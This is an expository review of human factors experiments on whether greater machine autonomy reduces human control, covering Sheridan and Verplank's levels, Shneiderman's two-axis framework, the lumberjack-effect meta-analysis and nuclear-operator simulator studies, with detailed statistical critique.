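# Do human control and machine autonomy trade off? The evidence from adaptive automation experiments

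## The question, the two views and what would test them

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has a long-running dispute about automation and human control. Engineers have often assumed that a machine can gain autonomy only if the people who use it lose control. A newer school holds that a well-designed system can offer a great deal of both. The dispute developed around undersea robots, aircraft and process plants. The builders and regulators of AI systems now face the same question, because they want software that acts on its own and also want people to stay in charge of it.

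The dispute is hard to settle because "control" can mean different things, as an aircraft autopilot shows. In cruise, the autopilot holds heading and altitude while the pilots watch. The pilots are barely in control in the sense of doing the flying, but they still have the say, since they chose the altitude, can change it with a knob and can disconnect the autopilot with one button. If a faulty sensor starts to feed the autopilot a wrong airspeed, the pilots need to notice, work out what has gone wrong and recover the aircraft before it stalls. Having the knob and the button doesn't guarantee that they will.

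The word "control" covers three things. *Involvement* is how much of the work the human does. *Authority* is the power to decide who does what, to veto and to override. *Capacity to intervene* is the ability to notice a failure, understand it and correct it in time. Pilots in cruise have little involvement and full authority, but their capacity to intervene is uncertain. That uncertainty is more pressing when someone has to answer for the outcome. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a study of pilot control, warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially where society still holds them responsible for what the system does. Legal and philosophical standards for "meaningful human control" reflect the same worry about AI.

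### The one-dimensional view

The idea of a single scale usually goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Because no fully autonomous robots existed for this work, Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways to divide a decision between a human and a computer. Six of them, in the condensed form that later authors reproduce, are as follows.

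| Level | The computer | The human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no assistance | takes all decisions and actions |
| 3 | narrows the options down to a few | chooses among them |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion after approval | approves or refuses |
| 6 | acts after a limited time for a veto | can veto within that time |
| 7 | acts, then informs the human | learns of it afterwards |
| 10 | decides everything and acts | has no part |

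On this scale a trade-off is unavoidable, because each step up transfers some control from the human to the computer. No level combines greater machine autonomy with undiminished human control. This follows from how the levels are worded, not from experimental evidence.

The human also loses different things as the level rises. At the lower levels, the human mostly loses involvement, because the computer finds and narrows the options while the human still chooses. From level 5 to level 7, the human loses authority. The computer needs the human's approval before it acts at level 5, gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6, and informs the human only after acting at level 7. The list leaves out the human's capacity to intervene, even though the usefulness of a veto at level 6 depends on how much the human can understand in the time allowed.

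Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, found more faults of this kind. If the computer filters the options and the human cannot otherwise learn what they were, it is unclear which of the two holds the power, yet the scale ranks that arrangement low. In the fuller wording of level 6, the human learns of an action in time to stop it, but the accompanying list of human functions does not include "stop". Johnson and colleagues also pointed out that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers extended it to whole activities of human-machine teams. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously readers took the levels. He and Verplank had expected better computers to put greater demands on some human functions, a more careful position than the one their successors drew from the table.

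One refinement matters for the experiments. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages. Take two aircraft on converging paths:

- detecting the other aircraft is *information acquisition*;
- working out that the paths will cross is *information analysis*;
- deciding to climb is *action selection*;
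- climbing is *action implementation*.

A designer can set a different level of automation at each stage, so that a machine does all the detecting and predicting while the pilot decides what to do and flies the climb.

Every system now has four settings, so systems no longer fall along one line. Researchers have still combined the four into a single ranking, the *degree of automation*, which rises when the machine takes on later stages or works at a higher level within a stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis, used this ranking to pool the evidence for a trade-off from 18 experiments. The ranking is rough and has no rule for comparing a machine that analyses everything and suggests nothing with one that analyses little and suggests a lot.

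The single scale is still in use. *What to Automate* (2013) defines the level of automation as "the division of control between the human and the automation", so giving more control to the automation leaves less for the human. The standard levels of driving automation work the same way, as does the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor, and requires stricter governance at higher levels. It traces this approach back to Sheridan and Verplank.

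### The two-dimensional view

Johnson and colleagues had already divided autonomy into self-sufficiency and self-directedness. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do its job without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner can clean a room. It is self-directed if it is free from outside control, unlike a Mars rover under the tight command of NASA engineers. A machine at level 6 is fully autonomous in the first sense, because it can do the whole task, but not at all autonomous in the second, because it works entirely under human direction.

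The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave the fullest statement of the two-dimensional view in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He drew human control and computer automation as separate axes, each running from low to high. He thought the single scale, which he admits repeating in his own writing, had misled designers into thinking they must pick a point between human control and automation.

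Shneiderman's two axes, human control and automation, make four regions. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines have little of either. High human control with little automation suits activities that people want to master, such as playing the piano. High automation with little human control suits jobs that leave a person no time to act, such as those done by airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers. Shneiderman wants both to be high for complex and poorly understood tasks.

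Shneiderman illustrates all four combinations of automation and control with a pump that gives pain medicine to hospital patients. A drip with a fixed dose has little of either. A machine that picks the dose from body sensors is more automated, but it leaves the patient out, and the sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives the patient control, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman recommends a design that keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose the dose, explains the limits to the patient, and has a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

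Shneiderman gives the elevator as an example of substantial automation with appropriate human control. A passenger presses a button, sees it light up and follows the floor display, while software positions the cars and redundant safety systems keep them from falling. The passenger's control is authority over the destination, but the passenger does almost none of the work and could do nothing about a broken cable.

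The phone camera comes closer to the harder case. It sets focus and aperture automatically and previews the picture. If it focuses on a nearby bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the person on the screen to correct it. The user really can intervene here, but the conditions are very easy because the error is visible, one touch fixes it, and a bad first picture hurts nobody.

Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. By his account, its designers believed that it could not fail. It relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention it, and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override, so they were in command of the aircraft but lacked the capacity to intervene. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so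 Shneiderman recommends interlocks. For instance, pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. An interlock deliberately limits the operator's authority, so even on the two-dimensional view, more human control is not always better.

Shneiderman's paper discusses products, accidents and design principles, but it reports no study that raised the level of automation and measured the effect on human control. He calls for objective measures of both axes. He also concedes that people still lose skills they may need when automation fails, and still find it hard to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act. Those are two of the main reasons for believing in a trade-off.

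Without measures, even supporters of the framework can place the same system differently. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that calls the framework revolutionary, places a word processor with a spell-checker low on both automation and human control, while Shneiderman cites spell checking as a case in which careful design preserves the user's control. A reactor control room will be even harder to place. The framework has spread anyway. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents the decoupling of the two axes as Shneiderman's key insight, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes high control with high autonomy the ideal for AI design.

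### Automation that changes level during the task

Both views are easiest to picture when a designer sets the level of automation permanently. According to *What to Automate*, such fixed levels are responsible for many of the losses of efficiency and safety that automation has brought. The alternative is to let the level change during the work, which requires someone or something to start the change.

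In *adaptive automation*, the machine starts the change in who does what. Software might take over monitoring some gauges when it detects that the operator is falling behind, and hand them back later. In *adaptable automation*, the human starts the change, as pilots do when they engage or disconnect an autopilot. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis from North Carolina State University, describes mixed forms, in which human and computer suggest changes to each other and approve them. The literature uses many other names, such as sliding, flexible and adjustable autonomy, which do not reliably show who starts the change.

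With adaptable automation, an operator can hand over nearly all of the work and still have the authority to take it back, whereas adaptive automation may give the operator a task they didn't ask for, possibly at a bad moment. Two systems can therefore spend the same number of minutes at the same level of automation but leave their operators with very different amounts of control.

### Measuring awareness, workload and recovery

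An experimenter can more or less determine involvement and authority from a system's design. Capacity to intervene is harder to determine because it depends on what the operator knows and does when a failure occurs. Part of this capacity is *situation awareness*, which is knowing the system's current state, what it means and what will happen next.

The best-known way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict and asks questions. In a simulated process plant, the questions might be how full a tank is, whether that level is normal, and when the tank will overflow. The experimenter then compares the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. An easier method is to ask operators afterwards to rate their own awareness.

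The two methods measure different things. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which draws together 14 earlier reviews, reports that most studies found no significant correlation between self-ratings and answers to such probes. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just done well may rate their awareness higher than it was. This is a serious defect for studying control, because an operator whose machine has run smoothly all morning is likely to feel well informed, whether or not they are. SAGAT fared much better, detecting the difference that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. These percentages are a fair measure of SAGAT's sensitivity only if the researchers' expectations were right. Reviewers also disagree about whether the freezes disturb the work.

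Workload is the other standard measure. Most researchers use the Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. It is also a self-report, in which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In NASA's manual, the overall score is a weighted average of the six ratings. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) rates the index at only 38% on a checklist of good practice in building scales, although NASA calls it the gold standard for measuring subjective workload.

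In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. If awareness always moved opposite to workload, automation that reduced workload would also improve awareness. On the trade-off view, both would fall, because a person with less to do also has less reason to keep track. An experiment has to measure the two separately to show which happens.

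Neither measure shows whether the operator could rescue the system if the automation failed. While the automation works, an alert operator and a drowsy one may produce identical results. *Routine performance*, which is how well human and machine do together during that time, can therefore be excellent even when the operator is almost unable to intervene. To measure the operator's ability to intervene, the experimenter has to make the automation fail without warning, then record how long the operator takes to notice, whether the diagnosis is correct, and how well the operator does the task by hand (*return-to-manual performance*).

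Experiments with staged failures probably overestimate how well operators notice failures in real work. People who come to a laboratory for two hours expect something to happen, and after one failure they watch for the next, whereas a pilot may go years without one.

### What each view predicts

Experiments can settle the dispute about the human's capacity to intervene. There is little to test about involvement, because a human does less of a fixed task when a machine takes over part of it, even if some supervising work appears in its place. The autopilot's disconnect button is already evidence against the one-dimensional view of authority, because it leaves pilots the final say even when the autopilot does nearly all the flying.

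C(*a*, *d*) is the operator's capacity to intervene in a system with autonomy *a* and design *d*, where "design" includes the displays, the alarms and the rules about who may change the level of automation. On the one-dimensional view, C necessarily falls as *a* rises, whatever *d* is. Situation awareness and return-to-manual performance should therefore get worse with every increase in the degree of automation, even if the display is improved or the operator can change the level. A single sound experiment in which autonomy rose and operators coped with failure as well as before would count heavily against this view.

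The two-dimensional view requires only that, in some designs, C does not fall as *a* rises. This is hard to refute because its defenders can dismiss any failed design as a bad one. To make it testable, they have to say in advance which features preserve control. Shneiderman names several, including a continuous display of the things that matter, informative feedback and reversible actions. Experimenters can add or remove these features and see whether operators recover better with them.

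A third possibility is that C falls as *a* rises within every design, but starts higher or falls more gently when the design is good. Better design would then make the trade-off milder without removing it.

If better design makes up for the human control lost to autonomy, the result can look just like the two-dimensional view. Shneiderman's diagram of cars places 1980 models at modest automation and high human control, and a hoped-for 2040 car at a high level of both. Suppose such cars arrive and their drivers handle emergencies as well as drivers did in 1980. Design will have improved over the same sixty years in which autonomy rose, so we couldn't tell from the comparison whether the added autonomy made drivers worse at handling emergencies. A car with 2040 displays and less autonomy might prepare its driver even better.

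To tell the three possibilities apart, an experimenter has to vary the level of autonomy with the design fixed, vary the design with the level fixed, and make the automation fail in every condition. The experiment also needs enough participants to make a finding of "no difference" credible, since a small study can easily miss a modest negative effect.

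## Eighteen experiments on fixed levels of automation

Most of the experiments so far have varied only the level of automation. In an early and influential one, *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge, to help with the decisions. Participants differed in how much control they kept. After the expert system failed, those who had kept little control were slower to make decisions on their own, and this slowness was associated with low situation awareness.

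Researchers call this being *out of the loop*, where the loop is the cycle of reading a system's state, acting on it and reading it again. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, illustrate the danger with a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. One of its engines was gradually failing, and the autopilot held the aircraft steady with the rudder, so the pilots noticed nothing. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet. The crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the water.

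Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations for the problem. Operators might grow complacent and stop watching, lose their skills, or lose feedback because of the automation. They might also become passive, following decisions instead of making them. Endsley and Kiris thought this passivity was the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

The dispute about control depends a good deal on which explanation is right. If the problem is missing feedback, designers can restore it, and greater autonomy need not reduce the operator's control. But if people understand a situation mainly by working on it, no display can fully replace the work. Operators would then get some of their ability to intervene from being involved, which would give the one-dimensional view a mechanism.

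Kaber and Endsley divided the work more finely, into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each function to the human, the computer or both, which produced ten levels from manual control to full automation. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that drifted towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for those that got through, and there were too many to catch them all. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation stopped three times at random moments, leaving the student in manual control for a minute.

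While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped implement them. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies, which may have given them too much to think about. But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of the same kind of task, taking people out of implementation hurt their recovery after a failure, even though help with implementation was the most useful kind in routine work. Automating the choice between options was associated with higher situation awareness, which doesn't fit the idea that making decisions keeps people aware.

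Thirty students each had two failure trials, which makes sixty trials across ten levels, or about six per level, too few for one experiment to settle much.

### Pooling the results

The meta-analysis of 18 experiments was an attempt to get round this problem. It tested the *lumberjack effect*, the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation helps more in routine work and hurts more when the automation fails. The name comes from a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall".

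To pool the experiments, the meta-analysts first had to rank the systems in each one by degree of automation. NASA slides on the lumberjack effect show such a ranking for an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. A display of only the most threatening aircraft ranks above a display of all nearby aircraft, and a command to climb ranks above both. The ranking could handle every comparison that the 18 experiments required.

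The meta-analysts also ranked the results. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysts recorded only which conditions differed significantly, and gave tied ranks to those that did not. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when more automation always goes with a lower result, to +1, when it always goes with a higher one.

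Suppose an experiment compares degrees 1, 2 and 3, and performance is significantly better only at degree 3. That condition gets performance rank 3, and the other two share rank 1.5. There are three pairs of conditions to compare. In two of them, the more automated condition did better, in none did it do worse, and the remaining pair is tied. The version of tau that corrects for ties divides the two agreements by the square root of 3 × 2, because all three pairs differ in automation but only two differ in performance:

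τ = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 2 / √6 = .816

Four entries in the meta-analysts' table have exactly this size, two of them positive and two negative. Tau reflects only the order of the conditions, so a value of .816 could mean that the best condition was ahead by two seconds or by two minutes.

The pooled figures are plain averages of the experiments' taus, so a small experiment counts as much as a large one.

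| As the degree of automation rose | Experiments | Went up | Little or no change | Went down | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −.29 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −.24 |

The evidence for a benefit in routine work is strong. The evidence that return-to-manual performance and situation awareness decline is weaker, because the averages pass the usual 5% threshold only on one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Those tests are defensible here because theory predicted the direction beforehand, but on two-sided tests the probabilities rise to about 6% and 10%. The evidence for a fall in workload is weaker still. Its t value of −1.28 corresponds to a one-sided probability of about 11%, not the 5.6% printed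 beneath it.

The results on situation awareness deserve particular caution. Six of the 11 experiments found no loss, and the meta-analysts combined different kinds of evidence, including answers to SAGAT questions, self-ratings, and mistakes such as following wrong advice from the machine. People can follow bad advice for reasons other than poor awareness, and some of the spread in the results may come from the mixture of measures.

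### One aim or the other?

The meta-analysts nevertheless drew the strong conclusion that "appropriate function allocation can serve only one of the two aspects". One aspect was routine performance and workload, and the other was awareness and manual skill. They also doubted the older advice that a medium degree of automation serves both best, because each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk.

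The averages don't support the word "only." Four of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance found little or no decline, including one from 2004 in which the level of automation also changed during the task. These exceptions don't refute the one-dimensional view either. The meta-analysis counted every non-significant difference as a tie, and the meta-analysts thought this might have led them to underestimate the trends.

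Rank data also cannot show the shape of the decline. If recovery stays nearly level as automation increases and then drops sharply near the top, a designer could stop just short of the drop and keep most of the benefit with almost no loss in recovery. If recovery worsens steadily instead, no level offers that advantage, and the right choice depends on how often the automation fails and how bad a failure would be. The meta-analysts drew the first possibility in a diagram but could not test for it.

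The meta-analysts found no sign that clearer displays of what the automation was doing softened the trade-off. They were reluctant to conclude that displays make no difference, because they had too few experiments to detect one. Their results therefore concern what happens when autonomy rises in a given design, and leave open whether a better design would prevent the loss.

Another limitation is that only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Fourteen used students, and one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. The meta-analysts saw no sign that this affected the trade-off, but three experiments are few to judge by. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose work includes experiments with licensed nuclear operators, report that models of this kind have predicted little in their realistic simulators.

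### The critical boundary

The meta-analysts placed a *critical boundary*, where any harm from automation would begin, between automation that analyses information and automation that selects actions. Software that warns a controller of a coming collision is below this boundary, and software that recommends which aircraft should climb is above it. The explanation comes from memory research, which finds that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read. On this account, an operator who still chooses the actions should understand the situation better.

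Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on both sides of the boundary. In those six, the correlation between the degree of automation and return-to-manual performance was −.90, stronger than the −.34 for all the experiments together.

But only two of the six measured return-to-manual performance. One was Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), with a tau of −.816, and the other was an experiment that the same three researchers published in 2011, with a tau of −1. Two of the three also worked on the meta-analysis. Two results from one research group can suggest a boundary but are far too few to establish one. The overall finding also depends heavily on these two experiments. The mean tau for the other seven is −.17, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few experiments.

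The details of the 2012 experiment weaken the case further. Manzey and colleagues asked 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve in the oxygen supply, students had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand during the one-minute repair. One group of 14 had no help. A second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid also carried out those actions once the student agreed. Everyone worked manually for the first 40-minute block. The three aided groups then had their aids for three blocks and worked without them in the fifth.

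With the aids, correct diagnoses rose from 81–86% to almost 100%. Students with the most automated aid issued the right repair order in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups.

After the aids were removed, the students diagnosed faults as accurately as they had in the first block, and faster. The loss appeared only in how long the oxygen level stayed outside its safe range. Students who had received only a diagnosis, or a diagnosis and recommended actions, improved on that measure from their first block, presumably through practice. Those whose aid had carried out the actions got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues called the evidence weak, and obtained a significant difference by combining the two groups that had improved and comparing them with the third.

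So the groups on either side of the supposed boundary both did well, and results got worse only at the next step, when the machine went from recommending actions to carrying them out. The tau of −.816 cannot show where the decline began. The pattern is the reverse of the worked example above, with two conditions tied and the most automated one worse.

*Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a dissertation from Texas Tech University, found the break in yet another place. In its experiment, 72 people controlled simulated air traffic with automation at one of the four stages. When the automation became unreliable, people detected impending collisions more slowly at the higher stages than at the stage where the machine only gathered information. Even automated analysis, which lies below the critical boundary, slowed them down. The slower detection was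 linked to poorer awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations, which does support the general idea that lost awareness causes poor recovery.

The boundary has better support from experiments in which the machine keeps running but gives wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. Wrong information hurt the pilots' decisions more when the aid recommended a response than when it only described the icing. Some pilots followed a wrong recommendation even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it didn't fit. Rovira and colleagues found a similar result in a 2007 experiment on military command decisions.

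Manzey and colleagues also tested wrong advice and found no such difference. Near the end of the aided blocks, each aid gave one false diagnosis. Six of the 14 students with the diagnosis-only aid accepted it, as did seven of those who also got recommendations and five of those whose aid acted for them. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. Introducing any diagnostic aid did the harm, and further automation did not measurably increase it, though with groups of 14 the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

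These students had full authority to reject the diagnosis, and the experimenters had warned them that the aid was not perfect. Eleven of the 18 who accepted the false diagnosis had called up every reading needed to show it was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. A rule that operators must check the machine's evidence before approving its decision would not have helped those eleven, because they had already checked it.

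Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found evidence pointing the other way, using an earlier version of the capsule simulation. People whose aid acted by itself unless they vetoed it recovered better from a complete failure than people who received only recommendations. The veto group had spent more time cross-checking the machine's diagnoses, perhaps because it would act on them if they did nothing. Manzey and colleagues point out that the two groups worked under different time pressure and that practice had a strong effect, so the experiment doesn't show that a veto arrangement protects people. It does suggest that what operators do while the automation is running matters as much as how much the automation does.

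### A larger test

Small groups are a problem throughout this literature, but Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used much larger ones in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They trained 204 students to manage simulated air traffic and assigned 102 to each of two automated systems. The less automated system highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student had to judge whether they would come too close. The more automated system resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both systems missed six of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and fix.

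Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, a little under half a standard deviation, but did not resolve significantly fewer of them. This is good evidence that the added automation delayed their interventions. A twelve-second delay could be harmless when two aircraft are minutes apart and disastrous when they are close, so how much capacity to intervene the students lost depends on how much time the work allows.

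The experiment can't locate the critical boundary because it compared a system well below that boundary with one that carried out actions. Griffiths and colleagues also didn't measure situation awareness, so they couldn't test whether its loss caused the delay. The less automated system had a drawback too, since students using it intervened more often in pairs of aircraft that were not in conflict.

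Griffiths and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an operator's state predicts a poor recovery. Every three minutes, they paused the simulation and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average, and 1.40 times less likely for each point their fatigue did. These relationships did not differ reliably between the two degrees of automation.

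The students recovered worse when they felt busier, which fits poorly with the usual explanation of the lumberjack effect, that people recover badly because automation leaves them too little to do. Automation might therefore help recovery by relieving an overloaded operator and harm it by making the operator passive, with the net effect depending on how demanding the job is. Griffiths and colleagues found only a non-significant tendency towards lower workload with the more automated system, so their experiment shows little of the helpful effect.

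The researchers had hoped that trust ratings could tell a system when to change its level of automation. In their earlier experiment with the same highly automated system, students recovered more slowly after their trust in it rose. The new experiment did not reproduce that effect, and across both of its systems, students whose trust had risen were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict. Because two similar experiments gave different results, a rise in the operator's trust may not be a reliable signal for taking work away from the machine.

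## Licensed nuclear operators: an experiment that found no trade-off

Licensed nuclear operators know their plant, work in crews and follow written procedures, and these differences from students might affect the results. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant behind it. More automation did not measurably worsen the crews' handling of a failure, and by the study's measure it improved their situation awareness.

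### Stuck valves in a simulated reactor

The experiment took place in 2002 at the Halden laboratory in Norway and wasn't designed to test the lumberjack effect. Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system, software that guides operators through a procedure and can carry out some of the steps. Every crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation.

Each scenario began with a periodic test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, so the automation could not go on to the next step. The crew was supposed to fix this by shutting a separate block valve. Later, a disturbance such as a leak in the turbine hall brought the relief system into use, and the crew had to shut the block valve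 quickly to prevent a loss of coolant. The reactor then shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again.

The researchers measured response time, task performance, workload and situation awareness. They measured awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, operators rated from 1 to 6 how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers scored whether these ratings agreed with those of plant experts.

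Response time, task performance and workload did not differ reliably between the conditions. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, though the strength of this result depends on the test. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the slides of a talk by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), reports p = .05 for a test of any difference between the four conditions. A test for a steady rise gave p = .01 and a large effect; the trend explained about 30% of the relevant variation.

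The slides report 63 error degrees of freedom for the overall test. Eight crews in four conditions would give only (8 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 21, so the analysis presumably counted the operators individually. Members of a crew see the same events and talk about them, so their answers are less independent than answers from different crews. The p-value for the rise in awareness may therefore be too low.

### Awareness, ratings and sample size

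Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They welcomed a study of experts but raised five objections to it. The group included three of the four people who wrote the meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

One objection to IPAQ is that it covers only whether a valve's position is important, and an operator can know that without knowing whether the valve is open. A SAGAT question would test whether the operator knows the position. Wickens and colleagues added that IPAQ scores partly reflect general knowledge of the plant.

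Jamieson and Skraaning replied that freezing a realistic simulation can disturb the work, and that no awareness measure is well validated for process control. They also correctly pointed out that the meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures of awareness. General knowledge of the plant can't easily explain the result, because each crew worked in all four conditions with the same knowledge. But knowing what matters is only part of situation awareness. Operators also answered at the end, when they might have understood a problem that had confused them twenty minutes earlier. The result is weak evidence that automation kept crews aware of the plant's changing state, and no evidence that it made them less aware.

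Although awareness rose with automation, the operators themselves reported worse cooperation with it and more of the difficulties that come with being out of the loop. Both effects were statistically stronger than the rise in awareness, with F values of 14.69 for cooperation and 5.12 for out-of-the-loop difficulties, against 2.68 for awareness on the same overall test. Wickens and colleagues accused Jamieson and Skraaning of giving too little weight to data that did not suit their argument.

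Jamieson and Skraaning think that the lumberjack effect concerns what operators do, not how they feel about automation, and that the ratings could reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation. Self-ratings are poor evidence of awareness, but they can still give early warning of trouble, because a crew may keep its performance up for a while by trying harder. The flat workload results are evidence against such extra effort here, but they don't rule it out.

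The small sample is a more serious problem. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' study were slower with more automation by a little under half a standard deviation. A comparison of eight crews could easily miss an effect of roughly that size.

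Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that the statistical power of the original analysis may have been somewhat weak. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which raised the power to .94, and again found no reliable effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This is a good answer to the objection that they had too few measurements, but a less complete one about crews in general, because extra scenarios add more information about the crews in the study than about crews elsewhere.

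A high p-value also can't show that an effect is absent. Bayesian statistics offer a more direct test, the *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = P(data | no effect) / P(data | lumberjack effect)

A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and by a common convention values above 10 count as strong evidence. Suppose a reader thinks the lumberjack effect is four times as likely as no effect, and an experiment gives a Bayes factor of 6 in favour of no effect. The reader's odds for no effect were 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 6 gives 6 to 4, so the reader should now slightly favour no effect.

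To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers must state in advance how large a lumberjack effect they expect. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that such assumptions are subjective, but readers could at least inspect them, and researchers could base them on earlier experiments. With an expected effect of half a standard deviation, small samples would often give a Bayes factor near 1, which would show that the experiment provided little evidence either way.

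### Did the automation fail?

The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation improved normal work while worsening performance during failures. This gap matters less for the question of human control than for the lumberjack effect, because the one-dimensional view predicts a loss of capacity to intervene whether or not routine work improves. But a routine benefit would have shown that the three automated versions made a real difference to the work. Without that evidence, the experiment may have found no harm because the automation barely changed what the crews did.

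Jamieson and Skraaning's slides also describe an earlier experiment, on a French simulator, that did measure routine performance. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. This pattern is consistent with the two-dimensional view, but most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and nobody required them to use the procedure system. The reported degrees of freedom fit a sample of only six.

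It is unclear whether the Halden experiment measured routine performance or performance after a failure. In a table from 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning entered its null result under routine performance and left the column for return-to-manual performance empty. In the 2020 article, they treated task performance as failure performance. Both labels make some sense, because the valve had failed but the procedure software was still working.

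Wickens and colleagues objected that a proper test of the lumberjack effect requires the support system itself to fail, for instance by disappearing or suggesting a wrong step. Software that helps a crew manage faults might well improve how the crew handles a stuck valve, as long as the software keeps working.

Skraaning and Jamieson took up the question of what counts as a failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly, and used three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. Their taxonomy has three main categories:

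- In an *elementary automation failure*, the automation itself breaks down, for example through a loss of power or a programming error.
- In a *systemic automation failure*, the automation runs but works badly with the rest of the system. A faulty sensor may trigger it at the wrong moment, or it may hide a failing component.
- In a *human-automation interaction breakdown*, the design doesn't suit the people using it, as when the automation enters a mode they can't see.

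The taxonomy puts human and organisational mistakes, such as switching off the automation by accident, in a separate group.

The Boeing 747 over the Pacific belongs in the systemic category because its autopilot worked as designed and hid the failing engine. A definition limited to broken automation would leave out this case, even though it is one of the clearest examples of a crew losing the ability to intervene. Jamieson and Skraaning are therefore right that a plant failure can be a fair test of human control. The stuck valve was probably an easier test than the failing engine, though, because a procedure that stops gives the crew a clue that something is wrong.

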